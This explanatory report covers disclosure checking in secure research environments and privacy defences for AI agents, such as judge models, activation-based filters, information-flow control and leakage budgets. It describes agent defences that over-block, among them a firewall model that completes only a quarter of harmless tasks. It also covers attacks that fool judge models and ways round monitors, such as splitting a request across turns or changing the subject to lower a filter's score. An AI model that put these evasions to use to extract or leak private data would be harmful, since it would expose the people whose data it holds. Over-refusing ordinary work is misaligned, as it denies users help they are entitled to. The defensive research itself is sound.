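Secure research environments traditionally applied fixed rules without exception, such as a minimum count for every cell of a table. Many now use the same thresholds as a starting point for judgement, because results that look alike can differ in what they disclose. For example, a fixed rule against zeros would block a table showing that nobody in a town earned more than £30,000, which reveals something about every resident. It would also block a table showing that nobody born without a certain organ developed cancer of that organ, which reveals nothing.

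Under this principles-based approach, a researcher can request an exception by showing that the result is important, that it discloses nothing sensitive and that the case is exceptional. The checker makes the final decision. Checking takes time and skilled staff. Two experts typically check each output, according to *SACRO*, a project page from the British research programme DARE UK.

### Hiding four cells to protect one company

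Suppose a researcher wants to release this table of food companies' annual sales, in millions of pounds. The asterisks mark the cells that the checker will end up hiding:

| | North | South | West | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bakeries | 40* | 30* | 50 | 120 |
| Breweries | 100* | 60* | 40 | 200 |
| Dairies | 60 | 70 | 50 | 180 |
| Total | 200 | 160 | 140 | 500 |

The North has twelve breweries, so that cell passes a minimum count of ten. But the largest brewery sells £85 million, the second largest £7 million and the other ten £8 million between them. The second largest can subtract its own sales from the £100 million total and learn that the largest sells at most £93 million, which is only 9% above the true figure.

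A dominance rule catches this. Under the NK rule, a cell passes only if its N largest contributors supply less than K% of the total. Preen and colleagues' software sets N at 2 and K at 90 by default. Here the two largest breweries supply (85 + 7)/100 = 92%, so the checker hides the cell.

Anyone can recover the North's hidden brewery figure from the brewery row, since 200 − 60 − 40 = 100, or from the North's column. The checker therefore has to hide another figure in each, say the South's breweries and the North's bakeries. But the South's column still gives 160 − 30 − 70 = 60 for its breweries, and the brewery row then gives 100 for the North's. Hiding the South's bakeries as well prevents this calculation. Statisticians call the three extra hidden cells secondary suppressions.

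Readers can now work out only that the North's bakeries and breweries have combined sales of £140 million and that the hidden bakery figures add up to £70 million. The North's bakeries could account for anything from £0 to £70 million, so its breweries sell between £70 million and £140 million.

This protection fails if a reader learns any of the four hidden figures. If a bakers' association publishes its total of £30 million for the South, the North's bakeries must sell 70 − 30 = £40 million and its breweries 140 − 40 = £100 million. The checker would have to know about the association's figure to prevent this.

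### Software that assists the checkers

Preen and colleagues' software, ACRO, runs many of these checks while the researcher works. The researcher puts "acro" in front of the usual command for making a table. ACRO then makes the table, tests each cell and reports the reason for any failure. It can read the underlying records, so it can count the breweries and add up the two largest. ACRO is part of a larger toolkit, SACRO, which also includes a program for staff to view the results and record their decisions.

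The designers grouped statistics with similar risks into 14 families, so that they didn't need a separate rule for each type of output. Histograms and pie charts, for example, fall under the rules for tables of counts. A pass means only that the output has met a minimum standard, and a person still reviews it. If an output fails, the researcher can request an exception, and the software records the reason given.

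ACRO can also delete the records behind a failed cell and recalculate the totals. The brewery total would then be £100 million instead of £200 million, and subtracting the South and West would give zero. But if an earlier table gave the total as £200 million, a reader can recover the hidden figure by subtracting the new total from the old one. ACRO does not yet compare tables to catch this. Its designers say that organisations often lack clear rules for such comparisons, and that the software would need to find the earlier outputs and get more information about them from the researcher. In *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, the project's 2023 final report, Smith, Albashir and colleagues call this kind of subtraction, known as differencing, a major problem for all research environments, with "no current satisfactory solution".

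Evidence on accuracy is limited. One Scottish environment tried SACRO on past projects and reported that it matched the accuracy of a human checker, but the report doesn't give the number of outputs or errors. According to the report, checks could take over ten days at some busy sites, and usually took longer for machine-learning outputs. Later trials revealed more ordinary problems. Green's summary of them for DARE UK gives the example of a well-established command that prepares data and fits a regression in one step. SACRO could not interpret it, so researchers had to do the two steps separately.

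### When the output is a trained model

A checker can't read a trained model the way they can read a table, because the model is a file of numerical weights. Those weights may contain details of individual training records. *Machine Learning Models Disclosure from Trusted Research Environments (TRE), Challenges and Opportunities* (2021) found that research environments had no mature process for checking models and relied partly on manual checks that were probably unsuitable.

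The most common test is membership inference, in which an attacker who has a person's record guesses whether the model was trained on it. If everyone in the training data had HIV, correctly guessing that the record was included reveals the person's diagnosis. One leading method trains many reference models on similar data, some with the person's record and some without. It then checks whether the model being tested predicts that record about as well as the models trained with it or those trained without it.

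Preen and Smith (2025), in *A Hierarchical Approach for Assessing the Vulnerability of Tree-Based Classification Models*, used 100 reference models for this attack, which takes a lot of computing. They also looked for cheaper warning signs by adapting the checks for ordinary statistics:

- Checkers typically require a regression to have at least ten more records than adjustable parameters. By the same rule, a neural network with a million weights would need more than a million training records.
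- A decision tree sorts people into groups as a table does, so each group should contain a minimum number of people.
- A model that is completely certain of its prediction may reveal a fact about everyone in a group, as the clinic's table did when all three patients in LS8 had diabetes.

In their tests on tree-based models, these signs were good evidence that a model was vulnerable, but a model without them was not necessarily safe. The riskiest settings were much the same across datasets, so researchers can avoid them before training. *Safe machine learning model release from Trusted Research Environments* (2022) describes SACRO-ML, a toolkit that checks a model before training and attacks it afterwards.

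The European Data Protection Board (EDPB), which brings together the EU's data-protection authorities, published its draft *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* in July 2026. The guidelines cover AI models as well as tables, and under them the same data can be anonymous for one recipient and personal for another. In one example, subtracting one pay total from another reveals an engineer's salary. One of the totals is in an internal report, so only people with access to that report can work out the salary.

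The EDPB suggests testing whether an inference depends on a person's data by comparing a release made with that person's records to one made without them, much like the comparison behind differential privacy. An attack can count as successful even if it works against only one person in a large dataset, but not if the attacker gets one salary right and can't tell whose it is.

A test that averages over many records is badly suited to this standard. *Model Weights, Airlocks and Sandboxes* (Brännvall, Forsgren and colleagues, November 2026), a paper from a Swedish research institute, points out that the guidelines call for testing but don't explain how to show that a test works. In the paper's example, a test that wrongly flags one record in a thousand will flag about one of 1,000 training records even if the model leaks nothing. Suppose two people's records do leak and the test catches both,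 making three flags in all. A model with no leak would still produce three or more flags about 8% of the time, so the result is weak evidence of a leak even though two people are exposed.

A test may also find nothing because its attack was weak. Brännvall and colleagues recommend trying each test on cases with a known leak, then reporting the smallest leak it can detect, its bias and its uncertainty. Staff of a secure environment are well placed to run such tests because they can set aside a random part of the data before training and use it for comparison. They should also test before the model leaves, since nobody can recall the weights when a better attack appears. Training with differential privacy puts a limit on leakage that also holds against future attacks, but the guidelines don't mention it, and Brännvall and colleagues know of no data-protection authority that has set an acceptable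 value for the privacy loss.

### Current rules on AI models

Official policies differ widely. UK LLC, which gives researchers access to data from long-running British population studies, bans AI models from entering or leaving its environment. Its policy, last updated in May 2026, covers pre-trained models and their weights, so it rules out almost any agent built on an existing language model. UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* limits what researchers may do with publicly accessible generative models. The ONS and the Australian Bureau of Statistics don't seem to have published rules specifically on language models in their environments.

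Others are working towards controlled release. *Enabling AI Research within a Trusted Research Environment* (Hotchkiss, Squires and Thompson, 2025) presents a framework for assessing the risk of releasing a model. *How to safely RELEASE-AI models* (Crespi-Boixader, Li and colleagues, 2026) makes 28 recommendations, each assigned to a role such as researcher or environment operator. It also groups projects by the likelihood of an attack and the harm a leak would do. According to Brännvall and colleagues, the Finnish health-data authority asks applicants to fill in a questionnaire about how they built their model. EU law on health data requires officials to review each download request so that only non-personal data leaves the environment.

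None of this is an established test for language models. Models trained on text such as clinical notes may memorise fragments of it, and DARE UK's *TransPECT* describes a 12-month project to develop a test for these models.

### What an agent's operator can copy

Human checkers deal with familiar kinds of output. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Outputs Policy*, for example, allows only aggregated data to leave its NHS records platform. An operator can do something similar by giving the agent a release tool that accepts requests for only a few types of table and calculates them from the records. DataSHIELD, a system that Preen and colleagues describe, sets a precedent by limiting researchers to a restricted set of commands and never showing them the underlying data. But restricting outputs this way removes much of the reason for using a language agent. A summary of a complaint or a choice of web page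 belongs to none of the 14 families, and no dominance rule applies to it.

The number of releases is a bigger obstacle to human review. A company whose agents complete 500 tasks a day, with 40 messages, tool calls and other releases per task, would have 20,000 releases to check. At five minutes each, that would take about 1,670 hours a day, or more than 200 full-time staff. A person can realistically check only finished products, such as a monthly report or a file for another company. The operator would have to keep the agent's other activity inside the environment, with no web access and no messages to outsiders. That suits an agent that analyses payroll data overnight, but not one that answers customers or books hotels.

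Accountability carries over if the user is an employee with a named account, since the company can train and discipline that person. The threat of losing a career can't deter the agent, so a human has to take responsibility for each request. In a public service, named accounts provide little accountability. Brännvall and colleagues cite an AI provider's report of campaigns that used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to copy its models' abilities. The EDPB also expects agents to reduce the time and cost of identifying people, which makes it riskier to assume that recipients won't try.

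Operators should be able to keep a record of earlier outputs more easily than research environments can, because software can log everything an agent releases and who receives it. But somebody still has to work out what a new table reveals when combined with the old ones, and research environments haven't solved that problem. Automated limits on the total leakage are one possible way around it.

### Could a language model do the first check?

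No one seems to have published a test of a language model as an output checker for a secure research environment. The closest evidence comes from a small model that Liu and colleagues trained to spot differencing, which missed one attack in five and refused some safe dialogues. If a person reviewed its refusals, the mistaken ones would mainly take up staff time. But if staff looked only at what the model flagged, the attacks it missed would get through unseen.

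Ordinary software should do the arithmetic. A program with the records can apply the dominance rule exactly, but a language model given only the finished table can't, because the table doesn't show how much each brewery sold. A model might be more useful for reading the text around a table, finding earlier outputs about the same people, or trying to infer a protected fact before release. Using a model to judge exception requests is riskier, because an agent trying to get a result released can write a much more persuasive reason than the professor's, and reading it could sway the model's decision.

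In 2023, the SACRO team and its partners published eight principles for automated checking in their *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk*. The ONS was among the organisations that agreed to adopt them. Smith and colleagues say the public expects automated checking to be "an extra pair of eyes" that supports staff without replacing them.

An operator could test how far to trust a language model in this role by adding outputs that contain known disclosures to those it reviews and counting how many it misses. Brännvall and colleagues recommend this kind of validation for attacks on trained models. Even if the model catches all of 60 planted disclosures, its true miss rate could be about 5%, and the result would apply only to disclosures like the planted ones.

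## Limiting what a recipient can learn over a whole task

The three answers that together identified Chloe as the employee under investigation each complied with company policy. To stop such answers, software has to consider more than the current message. It also has to work without human review, because people can't check everything an agent sends. Developers have tried replacing the pattern filter with a second language model that judges each message, information-flow control that tracks where sensitive data goes, or a budget that limits how much a recipient can learn over a whole task.

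### A second model as judge

A judge model checks whether what the agent is about to send is appropriate for the recipient. PrivacyChecker, a 2025 system, uses a model to identify each flow of information in the agent's work and allow or deny it according to social norms. Unlike a pattern filter, such a judge can let a diagnosis go to a doctor but block it from going to an employer.

The judge is vulnerable because it reads text the other party helped to write. In *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow*, Shim, Karim and colleagues (2026) tested five defences that rely on a model's judgement. Their new attacks disguised requests for private information as ordinary work, and the defences leaked between 13.3% and 89.9% of the sensitive items. One defence, a firewall model that checks every outgoing message, let through 54% to 64% of the items, yet blocked so much else that the agent completed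 only 25.1% of harmless tasks. In a smaller test on live Gmail and Notion accounts, one attack extracted 34.7% of the items from an agent with PrivacyChecker, whose advice the agent could ignore. The agents in the main tests ran on DeepSeek-V3.2, a 2025 model, and a current one might be harder to fool.

Judges also miss leaks when nobody is trying to deceive them, because they consider one message at a time. In *OCELOT*, Xie and Li (2026) ran agents on tasks of up to 50 steps and measured what an attacker could infer from everything released so far. With PrivacyChecker or FlexGuard, another per-message judge, the leakage grew steadily and passed 4 bits between steps 18 and 24. At 4 bits, a recipient is 16 times as likely to guess the secret as at the start.

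### Reading the model's internal state

As a language model processes a prompt, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. *NEUROFILTER* (Das and Fioretto, 2026) describes a filter that uses these numbers instead of the text. Das and Fioretto recorded a model's activations for prompts that tried to extract private information and for harmless prompts, then fitted a set of weights, w, that separates the two groups. For a new prompt with activations a, the filter refuses if the score a · w is above a threshold.

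In a long conversation, each prompt may look harmless. NeuroFilter therefore measures how the activations change from one turn to the next, with a separate set of weights trained on such changes. If a₁, a₂ and so on are the activations after each turn, the running score after turn t is

C = (a₁ − a₀) · w + (a₂ − a₁) · w + … + (aₜ − aₜ₋₁) · w

Suppose three turns add 1, 2 and −1 to the score. It goes from 1 to 3 and then down to 2, so a filter with a threshold of 2.5 refuses at the second turn.

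The terms in the middle of the sum cancel, which leaves C = (aₜ − a₀) · w. The score therefore depends only on how far the model's state has moved since the start, so it can fall even though the recipient still knows everything they have learned. For example, a recipient who gets two useful answers and then changes the subject may lower the score.

In about 40 test conversations set in a simulated insurance office, NeuroFilter caught every attack within three turns for all three models in the main comparison, with few false alarms. Llama Guard, a general safety model, missed 65% of the attacks and flagged every harmless conversation. NeuroFilter adds about 0.06 milliseconds per turn, compared with 379 for Llama Guard, because it uses activations that the agent's own model has already calculated.

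A harder test used forbidden requests split into innocent-looking questions, much like the three about Chloe. Accuracy was above 80% after three turns and peaked above 90%. But these requests were for things like criminal advice, so the result may not apply to secrets.

An operator has to train the filter separately for each setting. The weights for the insurance office and for a scheduling assistant were almost unrelated, and fine-tuning the model can make old weights unreliable. The operator also needs access to the activations, which companies that rent a commercial model usually don't have.

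A more basic limit is that NeuroFilter detects what the asker seems to want, not what the agent has revealed. A manager planning staff cover might innocently ask the same three questions as the curious colleague and learn just as much. The filter also has nothing to detect when an agent volunteers private data.

### Information-flow control

Under information-flow control, software labels each piece of data, and anything the agent derives from that data inherits the label. A policy specifies which labels each recipient may receive. When the personnel agent reads the case file, its answer "Yes" inherits the file's label. The software blocks the answer, whatever its wording, because the curious colleague isn't cleared for case files.

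The drawback of labelling is that once an agent has read a protected record, everything it writes afterwards may carry the label, including harmless replies. Somebody has to decide when labelled content may be released anyway, a step called declassification.

CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues designed in 2025, protects agents from attackers who plant instructions in web pages and emails. It makes a plan from the user's own request, tracks the data that flows through each step, and blocks any flow that its policy doesn't allow. This blocking doesn't depend on the model's judgment, so an attacker gains nothing by persuading the model that a disclosure is harmless.

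FLOWSEAL, which Shim and colleagues built, labels records by owner, using facts such as who sent an email, so it doesn't rely on a model to identify sensitive records. Ordinary code intercepts every attempt to send or share something, so the agent can't skip the check. The code lets messages through to trusted recipients and stops those to blocked ones. For anyone else, a separate model handles declassification by comparing the message with the protected records and returning "SAFE" or "BLOCKED". This model doesn't receive the conversation as input, so the other party can't easily influence it.

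Across eight attacks, FLOWSEAL leaked between 0% and 3.3% of the sensitive items. The agent completed 72.4% of harmless tasks, compared with 75.9% for the best of the other defences. Shim and colleagues also disabled parts of the system to find out which ones mattered. These are the results, with leakage measured under one of the new attacks:

| Version | Items leaked | Harmless tasks completed |
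|---|---|---|
| Full system | 0.5% | 72.4% |
| Checking model replaced by "always block" | 1.3% | 0.0% |
| Checking model replaced by "always allow" | 24.9% | 79.4% |
| No interception of messages | 28.4% | 81.2% |

With "always block", the agent could do nothing useful because all the recipients were unknown and the data owners ignored requests for permission. The code guarantees that a check happens, but a model still decides what is safe.

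Shim and colleagues acknowledge that this model misses some paraphrases and that an attacker could split one fact across several messages that each pass the check. FLOWSEAL can also be too cautious. In a test where the owner would have agreed to share the data if asked, it completed 32.7% of the disclosures, compared with 61.0% to 85.6% for four other defences.

### Charging for each answer

A leakage budget is meant to stop a recipient from learning a fact piece by piece. Suppose the company decides that a colleague may learn at most 1 bit about who is under investigation. The colleague asks whether the person works in Leeds. Four of the eight employees do, so either answer reveals 1 bit. The agent answers, then refuses the next question, and the colleague's chance of guessing right stays at 1/4.

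The program has to decide how many bits to count against the recipient's limit before it looks at the answer. For "Is it Chloe?", a no reveals 0.19 bits and a yes reveals 3. If the program counted the bits in the true answer, it would refuse only when Chloe was under investigation, and the refusal would identify her. It must therefore count 3 bits for either answer and refuse the question whoever is under investigation.

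Xie and Li built OCELOT to enforce such a budget on working agents. It runs on the user's side and checks each message before it leaves:

1. A small language model marks the sensitive parts of the message. For each part, it gives the type of information and whether this recipient needs it, then proposes to keep it, make it less precise, replace it with a standard phrase, black it out or delete it.
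2. A fixed program compares these labels with written rules for the type of task. For example, the rules say that a flight-search site doesn't need a date of birth. The program treats any sensitive part that the model failed to label properly as high-risk, and normally allows it only to be blacked out or deleted.
3. The program looks up a cost in bits for each part, based on the type of information and the proposed treatment. If a part could be of several types, it uses the highest cost. It adds up the costs and multiplies the total by 1 for a service the task requires, 2 for a recipient that might be curious, or 4 for one that might be hostile.
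4. The program adds this charge to the total for the task. If the new total would be over the limit, it tries less precise versions of the message. If none of them both fits the budget and does the job, it refuses or asks the user.

The small model is there because fixed rules are bad at recognising sensitive meaning in ordinary text. But an attacker might manipulate any language model, so this one can only make proposals, not approve a message or set its cost.

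### Buying a flight

Xie and Li give the example of a user who tells an agent to find a flight from San Francisco to Boston for under $400 and buy it with a saved card. The budget is 4.0 bits. The agent first sends the request to a language model in the cloud, then searches for flights through a broker. Neither message contains personal details, so the total stays at 0.

To issue a ticket, the airline needs the passenger's legal name, at 1.2 bits, and date of birth, at 1.4 bits. The airline is a required service, so the charge is

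1 × (1.2 + 1.4) = 2.6 bits

This fits the budget and leaves 1.4 bits. The card details may go only to the payment processor. If the agent tried to send them to anyone else, the program would delete them, however much of the budget remained.

If the broker had asked for the name and date of birth during the search, that would have counted as 2 × 2.6 = 5.2 bits, over the limit. The program could have offered the broker less precise details, but the airline would reject a booking for somebody "born in the 1980s".

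These bit counts are only illustrations, and they are too low for most real cases. An airline that receives the exact date knows it for certain, so 1.4 bits would be right only if the airline already had a 38% chance of guessing it. If 16 dates were equally likely, the exact date would reveal log₂ 16 = 4 bits, the entire budget. If every date in the past 80 years were equally likely, it would reveal nearly 15 bits. A small budget therefore makes sense for partial clues, but not for details that a recipient must receive in full.

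### Results against judges and flow control

Xie and Li tested OCELOT on 500 simulated tasks, such as booking travel and retrieving medical records, with an average of 14 steps each. They measured leakage by having two language models try to infer the secrets from everything that had gone out. In a separate test, an attacker combined all the releases with public information and named the likeliest value of the secret:

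| System | Method | Average leakage | Tasks completed | Tasks that leaked over 4 bits | Secret recovered by attacker |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OCELOT | Budget | 0.31 bits | 91.3% | 0.0% | 4.2% |
| CaMeL | Flow control | 0.52 bits | 62.3% | 0.0% | 9.7% |
| RTBAS | Flow control | 1.18 bits | 80.5% | 16.4% | 27.3% |
| PrivacyChecker | Judges each message | 1.97 bits | 86.1% | 37.9% | 48.1% |
| FlexGuard | Judges each message | 2.13 bits | 87.4% | 41.3% | 52.6% |

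The leakage column leaves out recipients that the task requires. In the flight example, giving the airline the name and date of birth would count as zero. An average of 0.31 bits therefore means that OCELOT kept private details from everybody else, though the agent may have disclosed more to the required recipients.

The budget explains only part of the result. With a budget, a simpler monitor that could only send a message unchanged or block it still leaked more than 4 bits in 7.2% of tasks, and the agent completed 78.4% of tasks. A version of OCELOT with fixed rules in place of the small model leaked 1.07 bits, completed 81.9% of tasks and never went over 4 bits. Much of the improvement therefore seems to come from sending less precise versions of a message, and the small model adds to it by choosing those versions well.

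The comparison probably favours OCELOT. FlexGuard's developers describe it as a tool for content moderation, and CaMeL's main purpose is to resist planted instructions. The 500 tasks also came from the rules that OCELOT enforces. A fairer test used 200 tasks written by people and labelled by annotators who didn't use those rules. OCELOT leaked 0.61 bits and completed 85.4% of these tasks, still better than the other systems on both measures. It made tasks take about 18% longer.

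### What the guarantee covers

Xie and Li prove that the total charges for a task never exceed the budget. The program refuses any message that would take the total over the limit, and the proof holds even if an attacker controls the small model. But the proof covers only the charges, and the secret is safe only if they are at least as large as the true leakage.

The researchers set each leakage estimate by experiment. They showed two language models at least 500 examples of treated text and asked them to infer the secret. They measured each example's leakage in bits, using the probability the model assigned to its best guess. They then took the higher of the two models' results and set the estimate at a statistical upper bound meant to cover 95% of cases. The estimates covered the measured leakage in 96.6% of cases for the models used to set them and 92.1% for two stronger models. On the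 tasks that people had written, the estimates covered 89.4% of cases.

The excess averaged only 0.06 bits, and OCELOT has a safety margin and a second estimate that raised coverage against the stronger models to 95.3%. But if a task had 14 releases and each had an independent 7.9% chance of leaking more than its charge, at least one would do so in about two tasks out of three. A recipient may also have a better model than any of these four, or get one later. Differential privacy adds up losses in a similar way, but its limits hold against every attacker.

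With some safeguards removed, the leakage the program counted against the budget could differ widely from the actual leakage. Without the rule that treats unlabelled material as high-risk, for example, 14.3% of tasks leaked more than 4 bits, even though the program still enforced the budget.

#### Costs that don't add up

OCELOT adds up the bits leaked by separate details, which is safe only if each detail reveals about as much alone as it does alongside the others. That condition fails for the online pharmacy's two lists. A program that measured each list alone would count 0 + 0 = 0 bits, but together the lists reveal who bought the blood pressure monitor, a leak of 2 bits.

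Xie and Li partly deal with this by measuring what each detail adds to earlier ones, and by setting a joint penalty for pairs known to be closely connected. This works if the examples used to set the penalties contain the same combinations as the real task. In the pharmacy case, someone would have to realise in advance that the two lists are dangerous together. Patil and colleagues' defences had the same requirement.

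#### Secrets that nobody listed

OCELOT's main test covered eight types of private information: legal name, date of birth, card details, diagnosis, address, phone number, email address and account number. For each type of task, an expert writes the rules, others check them on at least 100 examples, and a team spends at least 20 hours trying to get round them. A company could add types such as "person under investigation" or "planned merger", but it would need to repeat this work and measure new costs.

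Xie and Li say that gaps in the rules can only make OCELOT too strict, because it deletes what the rules don't cover. This is true of fields whose form the program recognises as sensitive. In free text, the program may depend on the small model to notice a clue, such as a hotel guest's request for a fridge. In tests designed to make the model mislabel private details, 1.7% of attempts got past the program's checks, and 4.1% did on the tasks people wrote.

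Another gap is that OCELOT's program adds nothing to the total when it refuses, even though a refusal can itself reveal who has a diagnosis to withhold, as with the clinic's patients. The amounts it does add come from a table and don't depend on the true value, which avoids the problem with "Is it Chloe?".

#### Starting again with a new task

The budget applies to one task, so a recipient who deals with the agent in two tasks could gain 4 bits from each, or 8 in total, enough to pick out one person from 256. OCELOT applies its highest rate to notes that may be read in a later task, but this limits only the agent's memory, not the recipient's.

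The operator could keep one total for each secret across all tasks, but the agent could never discuss the subject again once the budget ran out. A recipient could also get around the limit by using another account, as with a log of database queries.

### Can paraphrasing hide a secret?

OCELOT doesn't let its model reword a message freely. Xie and Li argue that a paraphrase that keeps the meaning needed for the task still leaks the same information.

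*Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (Duddu and He, 2026) describes a system that relies on paraphrasing. The system answers questions about private documents inside secure hardware, so the server's owner can't read the documents. In one example, a document about Old English contains the protected names Tyne and Mercia. A user may ask which language people translated religious writing from, and the system should answer "Latin" without revealing the names.

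The researchers first trained the answering model to resist attempts to extract protected details. A second model then checks each answer and, if it finds a leak, rewrites the answer to remove the protected details and any indirect descriptions of them. The researchers tested this with three small models on three kinds of task. When attackers asked for indirect descriptions or spelled-out versions of the secrets, 10% to 89% of answers leaked after the training alone, compared with 1% to 5% after checking and rewriting were added. Accuracy usually stayed close to that of the original models, although one model's score on one task fell from 0.78 to 0.64. The check took 8.6 seconds per answer, and a rewrite took another 29.4 seconds.

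Parts of the test's design made this result easier to achieve. The researchers used Microsoft's Presidio to list the secrets in advance, so a secret that Presidio missed could leak without counting. They also used the same model, Qwen3-8B, to check the answers and to score the leaks. If it missed a paraphrased secret when checking, it might well miss it again when scoring.

Most importantly, they dropped questions whose correct answer overlapped with a secret, which are the questions Xie and Li's objection is about. If a user asks where Mercia was and its location is secret, no rewording can both answer the user and protect the secret. When the answer is "Latin", a rewrite can leave out Mercia.

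The two papers' findings are therefore more compatible than they seem. Duddu and He's rewriter succeeds by removing details, and OCELOT also deletes details or makes them less precise. Free rewriting can produce a more natural message and remove clues that are spread across several sentences. But each rewrite is different, so an operator can't look up in a table how much of the budget it uses. Duddu and He's system also checks each answer separately and keeps no total.

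### Whether data may flow, and how much

Lahjouji and Colaco recommend information-flow control to developers who can adopt only one advanced protection. Of the nine kinds of protection they compare, they find that only this one addresses both leaks that build up over several steps and inference across a session. They rate it as "emerging", meaning that researchers have results for agents but it is less established than access control or redaction.

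Xie and Li object that flow control can allow or block data but can't limit how much of it is shared. A system like CaMeL either sends the exact date of birth or blocks it, even when an age band might be enough. This is a plausible reason for CaMeL's 62.3% completion rate, although a policy written for these tasks might have raised that rate.

Some secrets, however, should not be released at all. A curious colleague has no legitimate need for even one bit about an investigation, and flow control can enforce this without estimating how clever the colleague is. A budget, by contrast, permits some leakage. Under the 4-bit limit from the flight example, the colleague could get all three answers about Chloe, because they leak only 3 bits in total. If the operator classed the colleague as potentially hostile, each answer would count as 4 bits and the agent would stop after the first.

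A budget is more useful when several recipients each need part of the truth, such as an age band or a region. The operator has to base the limit on the number of candidates, since 3 bits are enough to identify someone in a department of eight but leave 125 candidates in a company of a thousand.

OCELOT uses both methods. The rule that card details may go only to the payment processor is a simple form of flow control, and it applies even when none of the budget has been used. The budget limits what the agent can reveal through the details the rules allow it to share.
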